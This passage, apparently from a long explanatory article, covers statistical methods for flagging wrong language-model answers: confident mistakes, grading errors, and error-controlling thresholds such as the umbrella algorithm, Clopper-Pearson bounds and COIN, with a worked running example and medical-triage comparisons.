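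Sampling creates ties too. Five samples can split in only seven ways, from all the same to all different, so Arana and colleagues' entropy score can take only seven values. Most right answers had an entropy of exactly 0. A threshold that accepts only those scores keeps most right answers, but it also keeps any wrong answer that the model gives all five times.

### Confident wrong answers

A threshold that catches every wrong answer has to lie above the highest-scoring one, so the model's most confident mistake determines how strict the threshold must be. A good AUROC does little to rule out a very confident mistake. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked claims in biographies and found 83 true claims and five false ones, with an AUROC of 0.88. One of the false claims had a confidence of at least 0.90, while true claims averaged 0.92. Five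 errors are too few for a precise estimate, but catching all of them would have meant flagging many true claims.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested whether models make confident mistakes on questions they can otherwise answer correctly. They selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then put a short text in front of each one, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the questions the model now got wrong. For these wrong answers, they measured the probability of the first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy.

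Tests on Mistral models used, for each measure, the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. About 20% of the base model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more, so any threshold up to 0.9 would let through at least about a fifth of its errors.

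Llama also repeated some of its confident mistakes on TriviaQA questions when the introductory text changed. The mistakes under two different texts overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for equally large random selections of its wrong answers. Asking again in other words may therefore not expose them. The 10% to 40% range doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions the models knew and wrote texts to provoke errors.

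Phillips and colleagues studied the problem without provoking errors. They tested four small models, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, on general questions from TriviaQA and two sets of biomedical questions, BioASQ and MedicalQA. On TriviaQA, the better detector depended on the model:

| Model | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
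| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of almost exactly 0. The probe gave these tied answers different scores, and often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. The researchers therefore combined the two scores with another logistic regression. Averaged over the four models, combining the probe's score with semantic entropy, or with either of two entropy scores that take less compute, improved AUROC on all three question sets and usually improved the trade-off between risk and coverage.

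The difference mattered most when the target risk was low. When Ministral answered BioASQ questions, the system could reach a selective risk of 15% with the entropy scores alone only by withholding nearly every answer. With the combined scores, it could reach 15% without withholding so many. On MedicalQA, the hardest set, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet a target risk. The researchers also trained the combination on the same examples as the probe, which may have slightly inflated its results.

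A second model can provide the missing information without graded answers. MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes a measure by Kimia Hamidieh and colleagues that adds the disagreement among a model's own repeated answers to the disagreement in meaning between its answers and those of a few similar models. Choosing the other models from different companies was the simplest approach and worked best. On ten tasks, including question answering, translation and mathematics, the sum identified unreliable answers better than either part alone. The article gives no figures for the improvement, and notes that comparing models may work less well on open-ended tasks.

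Gorbett and Jana's results suggest how much a second model can help. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. With OLMo-7B answering and Qwen2.5-7B checking, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50. But the second model doesn't always help. When Llama-3-8B answered TriviaQA questions with a supporting text, its own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.89, while cross-model perplexity from Qwen2.5-7B had 0.77. And if both models have learned the same falsehood, comparing them will not reveal it.

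### Grading the answers

When a grader rejects a correct answer that the model gave confidently, the result looks like a confident wrong answer. The simplest grader accepts only answers that match the reference word for word. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, such a grader rejected "Hazell" because the reference was "James Hazell". Another answer was rejected because the reference wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, while the model correctly answered eight. Fixing such cases raised the measured accuracy of a DeepSeek model by four points and that of Claude Sonnet by three, and made both look much better calibrated.

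A looser grader counts shared words. ROUGE-L, a common one, counts the words that appear in the same order in the answer and the reference. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", one word in six matches, and the combined score for precision and completeness is 0.29. Researchers often require a score of at least 0.5, so this right answer would count as wrong.

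Grading errors distort the evaluation of some detectors more than others. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that grading errors unrelated to a detector's scores only add noise and pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Errors related to the scores push the AUROC systematically up or down. For example, a detector that multiplies token probabilities gives long answers low scores, and word-overlap graders tend to mark long answers wrong, so the detector appears to catch errors when it is only detecting length.

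Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with seven graders, on four models and four question sets. Detectors that used only the length of the answer did about as well as more sophisticated ones under the word-overlap graders, but did worst when a language model graded the answers. Four people also judged each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with them most. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also compared graders with people, on 200 answers from a Mistral model. ROUGE missed many of the wrong answers, and a language-model grader caught considerably more.

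Model graders make mistakes as well, and their verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt or from one run to the next. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for grades that flip at random with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With 5% of grades flipped, a true AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.86 if right and wrong answers are equally common. In the running example, right answers are more common, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.83. Flipping 5% of the grades marks 40 right answers as wrong and 10 wrong answers as right, so 40 of the 230 answers now marked wrong are really right. An operator should check the highest-scoring answers marked wrong by hand, because any one of them can set the threshold needed to catch every answer marked wrong.

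Picking the most favourable grader can also make a weak detector look strong. When Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged results over several model graders, a detector based on the least likely token in the answer ranked among the best three on 12.5% of the question sets. When they picked the most favourable grader for each set, it ranked among the best three on 50%. They recommend measuring AUROC separately with several model graders and averaging the results. With one grader, the typical random error in AUROC could be as large as 0.04, and using four roughly halved it. The grader should also be a different model from the detector. Otherwise, as Santilli and colleagues warn, both may make the same mistakes.

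Even a perfect comparison with the reference answer fails if the reference is wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks for wrong reference answers and badly written questions. In four of them, including the school mathematics set GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was larger than the reported error rate of leading models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar problem in image recognition tests. Of the errors made by the five most accurate models, 31% to 37% were on apparently mislabelled images in one analysis, and 42% to 48% in another. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so wrong labels are likely to account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

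### Five sources of the gap from a perfect order

Rabanser and Papernot compare a detector with an ideal one that releases every right answer before any wrong one. If the model answers a fraction a of all questions correctly, the ideal detector releases only right answers until coverage reaches a. At a higher coverage c, a fraction a/c of its released answers is correct. The gap is this ideal accuracy minus the real detector's accuracy at the same coverage.

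When detector A catches 100 wrong answers, the system releases 880 answers, of which 88.6% are right. A perfect order would reach 0.8/0.88, or 90.9%, at the same coverage, so the gap is 2.3 percentage points. At 70% coverage, A reaches 97.1% and a perfect order reaches 100%, a gap of 2.9 points. At the threshold where A catches every wrong answer, the gap is zero because all 120 released answers are right. But a perfect order could have released 800 answers without an error, so the gap has to be measured at all levels of coverage.

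Rabanser and Papernot prove that, with high probability, the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

| Source | What goes wrong | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | the question or its label does not settle the right answer | repeated labelling, training that tolerates bad labels |
| Limits of the model | the model is too simple for the task | a more capable model |
| Ranking error | some answers score above others that are more likely to be right | a score that uses new information |
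| Sampling error | the graded sample differs from the full range of questions by chance | more graded answers |
| Training and shift | training stops short of the best result, or new questions differ from the old ones | better training, methods that adapt to new data |

The sampling term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of graded answers, so halving the term takes four times as many answers. The other terms are harder to separate because a more capable model may also rank its answers better.

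The main experiments used image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it most, because this changed the order of the answers. In other tests, the gap widened as the researchers distorted the pictures more heavily, and when a cancer detector received images from a hospital not in its training data.

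## Setting a threshold that flags every wrong answer

An operator who wants the system to release no wrong answers can set the threshold in four steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of questions like those the system will face, leaving out any that helped to train the detector.
2. Grade the model's answer to each one.
3. Find the wrong answer with the highest confidence score.
4. From then on, release only answers that score above it.

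At the resulting catch-all threshold, the system using detector A releases 120 right answers and flags every other answer, including any right answer that ties with the highest-scoring wrong one.

### Why new errors still get through

The catch-all threshold flags every wrong answer in the calibration set because the operator chose it after seeing them. A new wrong answer may score higher. Suppose the calibration set contains n wrong answers and the model then makes one more mistake on the same kind of question. Each of the n + 1 mistakes is equally likely to have the highest score, and the new one gets through only if it scores highest. If there are no ties, the chance of that is

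1 ÷ (n + 1)

With 200 wrong answers in the calibration set, the chance is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. With only five, it is 1 in 6.

Each new mistake has a 0.5% chance of being released, so the chance of releasing at least one grows as mistakes accumulate. Over the next 1,000 questions, the model in the example will make about 200 more mistakes. The highest-scoring of the 400 old and new mistakes is equally likely to be old or new, so there is a 50% chance that the system releases at least one wrong answer. After 1,800 new mistakes, the chance is 90%.

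### The umbrella algorithm

An operator can limit the miss rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the system releases (one minus the catch rate), instead of aiming for zero. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) presents a method for this, called an umbrella algorithm, that works with any kind of score. It follows the approach of statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who limited the more serious of two errors and then made the other as rare as possible.

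The paper calls the more serious error type I, which in its cancer example is telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy. In selective answering, a type I error is releasing a wrong answer, and a type II error is flagging a right one. Some papers on language models reverse these labels. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) defines a false alarm as flagging a right answer, so limiting false alarms protects the keep rate but not the catch rate.

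The operator chooses two numbers: α, the highest acceptable miss rate, and δ, the acceptable risk that the threshold will break that limit. The algorithm then sorts the n wrong answers in the calibration set from the lowest score to the highest. If the system releases only answers that score above the k-th lowest, the probability that its true miss rate exceeds α is at most

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

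where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The algorithm picks the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than δ, because a lower threshold releases more right answers.

The formula comes from comparing the chosen threshold with an ideal one that flags exactly a share 1 − α of all the wrong answers the model could give. Each wrong answer in the calibration set has a probability of 1 − α of falling below the ideal threshold. The chosen threshold is too loose only if at least k of these n answers do so, and the formula adds up the probabilities of exactly k, k + 1, and so on up to n. The formula doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. If some scores are tied, the true risk can be lower than v(k).

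A simpler method is to pick a threshold that misses 5% of the wrong answers in the calibration set. Tong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 cases split about evenly between two classes. The scores followed bell curves centred on 0 for the class that had to be caught and on 2 for the other. For each data set, they chose the loosest threshold that missed no more than 5% of the sampled cases that had to be caught. About half of these thresholds had a true miss rate above 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the miss rate over five parts of the data, did no better. The umbrella algorithm's thresholds kept the true miss rate within 5% at least 95% of the time.

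The simple method fails so often because a miss rate measured on a sample is about as likely to be too low as too high. The formula gives these risks for the running example, with its 200 wrong answers:

| Wrong answers released (of 200) | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 58% |
| 9 | 45% |
| 5 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 2.6% |

Releasing ten wrong answers would match the 5% limit exactly on the sample. Releasing nine satisfies a weaker guarantee, that the miss rate will average at most 5% over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that such a guarantee can leave about a 50% chance of exceeding the limit.

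With δ at 5%, the umbrella algorithm allows four wrong answers to go unflagged. Detector A then catches 196 wrong answers and keeps 520 right ones, whereas it keeps only 120 right ones at the threshold that flags every wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues classified molecules, where the serious error is to call a harmful compound safe. Neural networks without a calibrated threshold exceeded the chosen limit for this error in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments, even when their overall accuracy was high. The umbrella algorithm kept the error within the limit. The formula printed in their paper swaps α and 1 − α, so it needs correcting before use. In the running example, the printed version would set k at 16 instead of 196, and the system would release 184 of the 200 wrong answers.

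Grading more answers makes the catch-all threshold stricter, because a larger sample is likely to include a mistake with a higher score. It usually makes the umbrella algorithm's threshold looser, because there is less uncertainty to allow for. With the bell-shaped scores from the simulation, the typical keep rates would be:

| Wrong answers in the calibration set | Keep rate, catch-all threshold | Keep rate, 5% limit with 95% confidence |
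|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 8% | 61% |

A threshold with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would keep 64% of the right answers. As the sample grows, the umbrella algorithm's keep rate approaches that 64%, which is the best possible result, while the catch-all threshold's keep rate approaches zero.

### How many wrong answers are enough

For a threshold that catches every wrong answer in the calibration set, k equals n and the formula shrinks to (1 − α)^n. This has to be no more than δ, so the operator needs

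n ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

If a threshold catches all of 59 wrong answers, the operator can be 95% confident that it will miss at most 5% of new ones. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 wrong answers, all caught. At 95% confidence, the number of wrong answers required is roughly 3 divided by the limit.

With fewer wrong answers, even the catch-all threshold can't support the limit, and the operator has to accept a higher limit or less confidence. At 90% confidence, 45 wrong answers are enough for a 5% limit. (Tong and colleagues print 29, which is the figure for a 10% limit at 95% confidence.)

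The same formula shows what limit each of detector A's operating points supports:

| Wrong answers caught (of 200) | Miss rate in the sample | Limit supported with 95% confidence | Right answers A keeps (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 10% | about 14.2% | 680 |
| 190 | 5% | about 8.3% | 600 |
| 196 | 2% | about 4.5% | 520 |
| 198 | 1% | about 3.1% | 480 |
| 199 | 0.5% | about 2.3% | 440 |
| 200 | 0% | about 1.5% | 120 |

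Catching 196 of the 200 wrong answers in the sample, or 98%, only supports a catch rate of about 95.5% on new questions. An operator who needs to be 95% confident of catching at least 98% would have to set the threshold so that A catches all 200, and A would then keep only 120 right answers (15%). With 236 wrong answers in the calibration set, A could miss one and still meet the requirement. If none of the 36 additional wrong answers scored unusually high, A could then keep about 55% of its right answers.

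The 95% confidence level applies to each row separately and assumes that the operator chose the limit beforehand. Choosing a row after comparing the keep rates can lower the actual confidence below 95%.

The number of answers to grade depends on how often the model is wrong:

| Limit on the miss rate | Wrong answers needed for 95% confidence | Answers to grade if 20% are wrong | Answers to grade if 2% are wrong |
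|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 295 | 2,950 |
| 2% | 149 | 745 | 7,450 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,495 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,975 | 149,750 |

These totals are averages. To have a 95% chance of finding 299 wrong answers, the operator would need to grade roughly 1,600 answers at the 20% error rate or 16,400 at 2%, so a better model requires more grading to support the same limit. The operator can also keep grading until it finds the 299th wrong answer.

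A large data set can therefore contain too few of the cases needed to set a threshold. Tong and colleagues applied their method to the Early Warning Project, which tries to predict state-led mass killings. Of 6,365 observations, only 60 came before the start of a mass killing. The algorithm uses half of these to train the classifier and half to set the threshold. With 30 cases, the lowest limit on the miss rate that it can guarantee with 90% confidence is about 7.4%. They suggest a limit of 20% if political scientists want false alarms on no more than 40% of the other observations.

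If a detector needs no training, as with one based on token probabilities, the operator can use every graded mistake to set the threshold. If the detector is a probe and half of the 200 mistakes are used to train it, the remaining 100 allow only one miss under a 5% limit. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, splitting the data at random several times and having the resulting classifiers vote reduced false alarms without breaking the limit, although their proof covers only a single split.

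Grading from the highest score downward can save work. With detector A, the fifth mistake sets the threshold for a 5% limit, and the grader would reach it after 525 answers instead of 1,000. The operator would still need to know roughly how many of the remaining answers are wrong, because allowing four misses requires at least 181 wrong answers in total. Grading a random sample of the remaining answers can give a cautious estimate of that number.

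The guarantee also assumes that the wrong answers are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. If one misleading document causes 20 of the mistakes, they provide much less information than 20 unrelated mistakes. If users start to ask different questions, the guarantee no longer applies. It also limits only the share of wrong answers that the system misses, not the share of released answers that are wrong.

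*Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to set the threshold without a minimum sample size. The method assumes that the measurements in each group follow bell curves with the same spread, and calculates the threshold from those curves. The paper's example is a data set of 181 people with lung cancer, 31 of whom had mesothelioma. Without the assumption, being 95% confident of missing at most 5% of mesothelioma cases would take 59 cases for the threshold alone. The method works with any number of cases, but the assumed shape must be right at the extreme scores, where there is little or no data to check it. That is risky for a detector like A, whose highest-scoring mistake is far above the other 199.

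### When some of the grades are wrong

Right answers that a grader marks as wrong often have high scores, so they raise the threshold. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the grading errors are unrelated to the scores, the umbrella algorithm still stays within its error limit but becomes much too strict.

In the earlier case, the grader flips 5% of its grades at random, so 40 of the 230 answers marked wrong are really right. With a 5% limit, the algorithm allows A to release five of the 230. But those 40 right answers score as high as the other right answers, so to release no more than five of them, A would have to flag about 700 of its 800 right answers.

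Yao and colleagues correct for this by estimating how far the measured miss rate is above the true one. Let m₀ be the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, and m₁ the share of answers marked right that are really wrong. Let F₀ be the share of answers marked wrong that a threshold flags, and F₁ the share of answers marked right that it flags. Then

measured miss rate − true miss rate = (1 − m₀) ÷ (m₀ − m₁) × (F₀ − F₁)

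In the example, m₀ is 190/230, or 0.826, and m₁ is 10/770, or 0.013, so the first fraction is 0.214. At the threshold where A has a catch rate of 90% and a keep rate of 85%, it flags 77.0% of the answers marked wrong and 16.0% of those marked right. The difference is 0.61, so the correction is 0.214 × 0.61, or 13 percentage points. Subtracting this from the measured miss rate of 23% gives a true miss rate of 10%, which matches the 90% catch rate.

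At each possible threshold, the adjusted algorithm calculates the limit from the noisy grades and subtracts the correction. It then picks the loosest threshold that gives a result no higher than α. If the operator knew the correction exactly, A could keep between 440 and 480 right answers, not far below the 520 it keeps with perfect grades. In practice, the algorithm must set aside some graded answers to estimate F₀ and F₁.

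Yao and colleagues tested this on 4,601 emails, where the serious error was to treat a genuine email as spam. They flipped some of the labels in the training data so that 5% of the emails marked genuine were spam and 5% of those marked spam were genuine. They set a 10% limit on the serious error, accepted a 10% risk of breaking it, and repeated the test 1,000 times. With a random forest, a common type of classifier, the original algorithm never broke the limit but let 15.2% of the spam through. The adjusted algorithm broke the limit in 8.0% of the repeats and let 12.0% of the spam through. With a simpler classifier, linear discriminant analysis, the adjustment reduced the spam let through from 31.4% to 22.6%.

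The operator has to supply m₀ and m₁, and it is dangerous to assume too many grading errors. In simulations where 5% of each group had the wrong label and the acceptable risk was 10%, Yao and colleagues got these results with their largest samples:

| Share of wrong labels assumed in each group | How often the threshold broke the limit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| 5% (correct) | 8.7% | 20.1% |
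| 3% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| none (original algorithm) | 0% | 26.8% |

The overestimate did more harm with more data. With the smallest samples, assuming 7% broke the limit only 13.6% of the time. An estimate that is right on average isn't safe either, because it will sometimes be too high. An operator should therefore assume fewer grading errors than it expects to find. It could get a cautious figure by checking a random selection of grades by hand. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does something similar when a language model is the judge in a test of another model's error rate. It uses answers with known correct grades to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and accounts for this when deciding whether the tested model passes.

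The original algorithm is no longer safe if the grader tends to accept wrong answers that look convincing, since these may be the ones with the highest scores. They would be missing from the list of wrong answers, so the threshold would be too low. The correction wouldn't reveal the problem, because it assumes grading errors are unrelated to the scores.

### Catching nearly every cancer

Medical researchers face the same choice when they use AI to clear normal scans without a specialist's review. Clearing a scan is like releasing an answer, and clearing a scan from a patient with cancer is like releasing a wrong answer.

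Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated this on 114,229 screening mammograms, of which 864 were from women who received a breast cancer diagnosis within a year. An AI model called Mirai gave each mammogram a risk score, and the researchers counted what would happen if no radiologist read those at or below a given cut-off:

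| Risk score cut-off | Cancers missed (of 864) | Catch rate | Normal mammograms cleared (of 113,365) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 99.7% | 11,284 (10%) |
| 0.04 | 31 | 96.4% | 33,535 (30%) |
| 0.05 | 49 | 94.3% | 41,078 (36%) |
| 0.20 | 223 | 74.2% | 84,997 (75%) |

The only cut-off in the table that missed no cancers also cleared no mammograms. With 864 cancers and a 5% limit on the share missed, the umbrella algorithm would allow 32 misses, so an operator could use the cut-off of 0.04 and clear about 30% of the normal mammograms. The cut-off of 0.02 missed three cancers, which supports a limit of about 0.9%.

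Other studies have cleared many normal cases without missing any cancers, but with far fewer cancers to catch. Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, looked at prostate biopsies that had been hard to diagnose. For each one, a pathologist had ordered an additional stain to help tell cancer from benign tissue. The researchers compared AI cut-offs from 0.5 down to 0.01 and reported how many of these stains the AI could have made unnecessary without missing a cancer. The last column below applies the formula for a catch-all threshold to their counts:

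| Laboratory | Cancer slides, all caught | Benign slides cleared | Limit supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stavanger, Norway | 105 | 104 of 129 | about 2.8% |
| Synlab France | 46 | 47 of 66 | about 6.3% |
| Synlab Switzerland | 99 | 34 of 65 | about 3.0% |

Even these limits are optimistic, because the 234 slides from Stavanger came from 99 patients, and slides from the same patient are not independent. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* covered 848 consecutive cases in Wales. The AI caught all 40 cancers, but the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate extended down to 91.2%.

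A system can also clear a high share of cases and still have a poor catch rate. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies in which AI sorted normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. In a study by Subramanian and colleagues of more than a million X-rays, the AI cleared 99.8% but missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones. In a hospital study by Dyer and colleagues, the AI cleared only 15.0% and missed 13 of the 3,307 abnormal ones. Most of the hospital's X-rays were abnormal, so that 15.0% included nearly all of the normal ones.

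The people who would otherwise do the work also make mistakes. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, radiologists who read every mammogram missed 148 of the 864 cancers. Of the 31 cancers that the AI would have cleared at a cut-off of 0.04, radiologists had also missed 13, so using the AI would have meant 18 more missed cancers. The researchers also considered whether radiologists with fewer mammograms to read might find more of the cancers they now miss. Finding 30% more would make up for the AI's misses at a cut-off of 0.05, but the 30% is hypothetical.

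## Setting a threshold that limits errors among released answers

The umbrella algorithm limits the share of wrong answers that are released. An operator who promises users that at most 2% of released answers are wrong needs to limit selective risk instead.

Limiting errors among released answers is a different problem from setting a floor on the catch rate. In the running example, the catch rate is always a share of the same 200 wrong answers, but selective risk is a share of the released answers, which change with the threshold. A stricter threshold can therefore raise selective risk, and so can harder questions.

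A limit on the error rate among released answers is easier to verify in one respect: the operator needs a sample of released answers rather than a sample of wrong ones, which are scarce when the model is good. If a model gets six of 300 graded answers wrong, the operator can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3.9%, and can release every answer if the limit is 5%. To be equally confident that a threshold misses at most 5% of that model's wrong answers, the operator would have to grade about 2,950 answers.

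### What a sample proves about one threshold

Suppose the operator fixes a threshold before looking at the grades, and the system then releases m answers from the calibration set, w of them wrong. The upper bound on the true selective risk is the number b that solves

Σ C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, summed from j = 0 to j = w

The left side is the chance of seeing w or fewer errors if the true risk is b. Any risk above b would make so few errors less likely than δ, so the operator can be 1 − δ confident that the risk is at most b. Statisticians call b the Clopper-Pearson bound. If there are no errors, b equals 1 − δ^(1/m).

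For detector A, with δ at 5%, the bounds are:

| Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers released | All answers released | Risk in the sample | Bound for one threshold fixed beforehand | Bound when choosing among all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 880 | 11.4% | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 160 | 40 | 760 | 5.3% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| 180 | 20 | 700 | 2.9% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| 190 | 10 | 610 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
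| 196 | 4 | 524 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 198 | 2 | 482 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 199 | 1 | 441 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 200 | 0 | 120 | 0% | 2.5% | 4.1% |

The strictest threshold releases no errors, but its bound is higher than those of the three thresholds above it in the table because 120 answers are too few to rule out a 2% risk. Detector B releases 400 answers with no errors, which lowers the bound to 0.75%. Both bounds hold only if the operator chose the threshold before seeing the graded answers. If the operator uses those same answers to pick a threshold that catches every error, the released answers are certain to contain none, so the absence of errors is much weaker evidence of low risk.

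### Why the loosest passing threshold can fail

The naive rule is to try every threshold and keep the loosest one whose sample risk is within the target. With a 2% target, detector A would catch 190 wrong answers and keep 600 right ones, as in the earlier table of targets. The sample risk is 1.6%, but the true risk could easily be above 2%.

Searching over many thresholds makes this worse, since each one is another chance to find a misleadingly low risk. Suppose a detector scored the 1,000 answers at random. Every threshold would have a true selective risk of 20%. The highest-scoring answer would still be right in 80% of samples, and in those samples a threshold that released only that answer would have a sample risk of zero. At least one threshold would therefore pass the naive rule in at least 80% of samples, however low the target.

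The naive rule can meet its target. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example for the MAPIE software library, simulates a judge that labels answers as hallucinated or not and abstains when its score falls between two thresholds. The target is for at least 80% of the answers labeled as hallucinated to be hallucinated. With the naive thresholds, the judge never abstained, and 81.6% of its hallucination labels were correct on new data, just above the target. Using thresholds chosen with a statistical guarantee, it abstained on 7.7% of the answers, and 88.0% of its hallucination labels were correct.

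One remedy is to divide δ among the candidate thresholds. If each of eight bounds has at most a 0.625% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%, so the operator can safely pick any of the eight thresholds. The last column of the table uses this stricter allowance. With A and a 2% ceiling, an operator who chooses among all eight can keep 480 right answers, compared with 520 if it had fixed the right threshold beforehand. Testing all 1,000 scores this way would allow each bound only a 0.005% chance of being wrong, and none of the eight thresholds would then meet the ceiling.

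### Searching by halving

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the number of tests by halving the search range each time. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), takes m graded answers, a target risk and an acceptable failure probability δ:

1. Sort the answers by confidence score.
2. Set the threshold at the middle of the list and count the errors among the released answers.
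3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson bound with δ/k in place of δ, where k is the base-2 logarithm of m, rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the target, move to the middle of the looser half. Otherwise, move to the middle of the stricter half.
5. Repeat for k steps in all.

For 1,000 answers, k is 10, so with δ at 5% each step gets 0.5%. Suppose the ceiling for detector A is 5%. The first step releases the 500 highest-scoring answers. At most four are wrong, so the bound is no higher than 2.5% and the search loosens the threshold. The second step releases 750 answers. At least 30 are wrong, so the bound is at least 6.2% and the third step tightens the threshold to release 625. If the errors are evenly spread between A's operating points, the search ends near the threshold that releases 700 answers, where the bound is 4.9%.

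The printed algorithm returns the last threshold it tried, whose bound may be slightly above the target. An operator should keep the loosest tested threshold that passed. The proof sketch also has a gap because it applies the bound as if each threshold were fixed beforehand, although every one after the first depends on the grades. To avoid this, an operator can pick ten candidate thresholds from the scores of other answers, which needn't be graded, and test each one with δ/10.

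Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on image classifiers with δ at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, they used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and about 5,000 to test it. The classifier was right 93.5% of the time without a threshold:

| Ceiling on selective risk | Risk on test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |

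On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the method could guarantee a 2% error rate at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the classifier's five best guesses.

### Testing thresholds in order

An operator can avoid dividing δ among the thresholds by testing them in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. This procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

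In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models. They start with a strict threshold and loosen it as long as the Clopper-Pearson bound stays within the ceiling. They state that, if the graded and future questions are independent draws from the same distribution, the chosen threshold's true selective risk is within the ceiling with probability 1 − δ. They justify using the whole of δ by noting that risk typically rises as the threshold loosens.

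Taken literally, the rule stops at its first test, because the strictest threshold may release only one answer. Even if that answer is right, the bound on the error rate is 95%. Meeting a 2% ceiling takes at least 149 released answers with no errors, so the operator has to choose a starting threshold beforehand. With a 2% ceiling, detector A fails its first test if the search starts at its strictest threshold. If the search starts at the next one, A passes three tests, fails the fourth and keeps 520 right answers, 40 more than when the operator divides δ by eight.

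In 100 random splits of CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's right answers with a 15% ceiling. An earlier method, conformal alignment, kept 49%. These averages count a split as zero if its test error exceeded the ceiling, which can make a more cautious method look better. For example, COIN can replace the Clopper-Pearson bound with Hoeffding's simpler one:

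sample risk + √(log(1/δ) ÷ 2m)

The Hoeffding bound is never tighter than the Clopper-Pearson bound. For detector A's 20 errors in 700 answers, it gives 7.5%, while Clopper-Pearson gives 4.1%. Yet with Vicuna-13B and a 25% ceiling, the Hoeffding version scored 92% and the Clopper-Pearson version 79%. A looser bound can't release more answers from the same split, so the difference must come from splits that counted as zero.

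Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, claim the same guarantee for a method called confidence-interval calibration. Their theorem covers a list of K thresholds fixed beforehand and allots δ/K to each. The algorithm they ran instead tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold, uses the full δ for each, and continues after one fails, so neither the theorem nor the argument for testing in order covers it.

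On TriviaQA, with a 10% ceiling on errors among released answers, the method released 94% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 52% of Qwen2.5-3B's. With a 5% ceiling, it released 72% of Llama's answers. For Qwen2.5-3B at that ceiling, it found no threshold in 34 of 100 splits and released 24% of the answers in the other 66.

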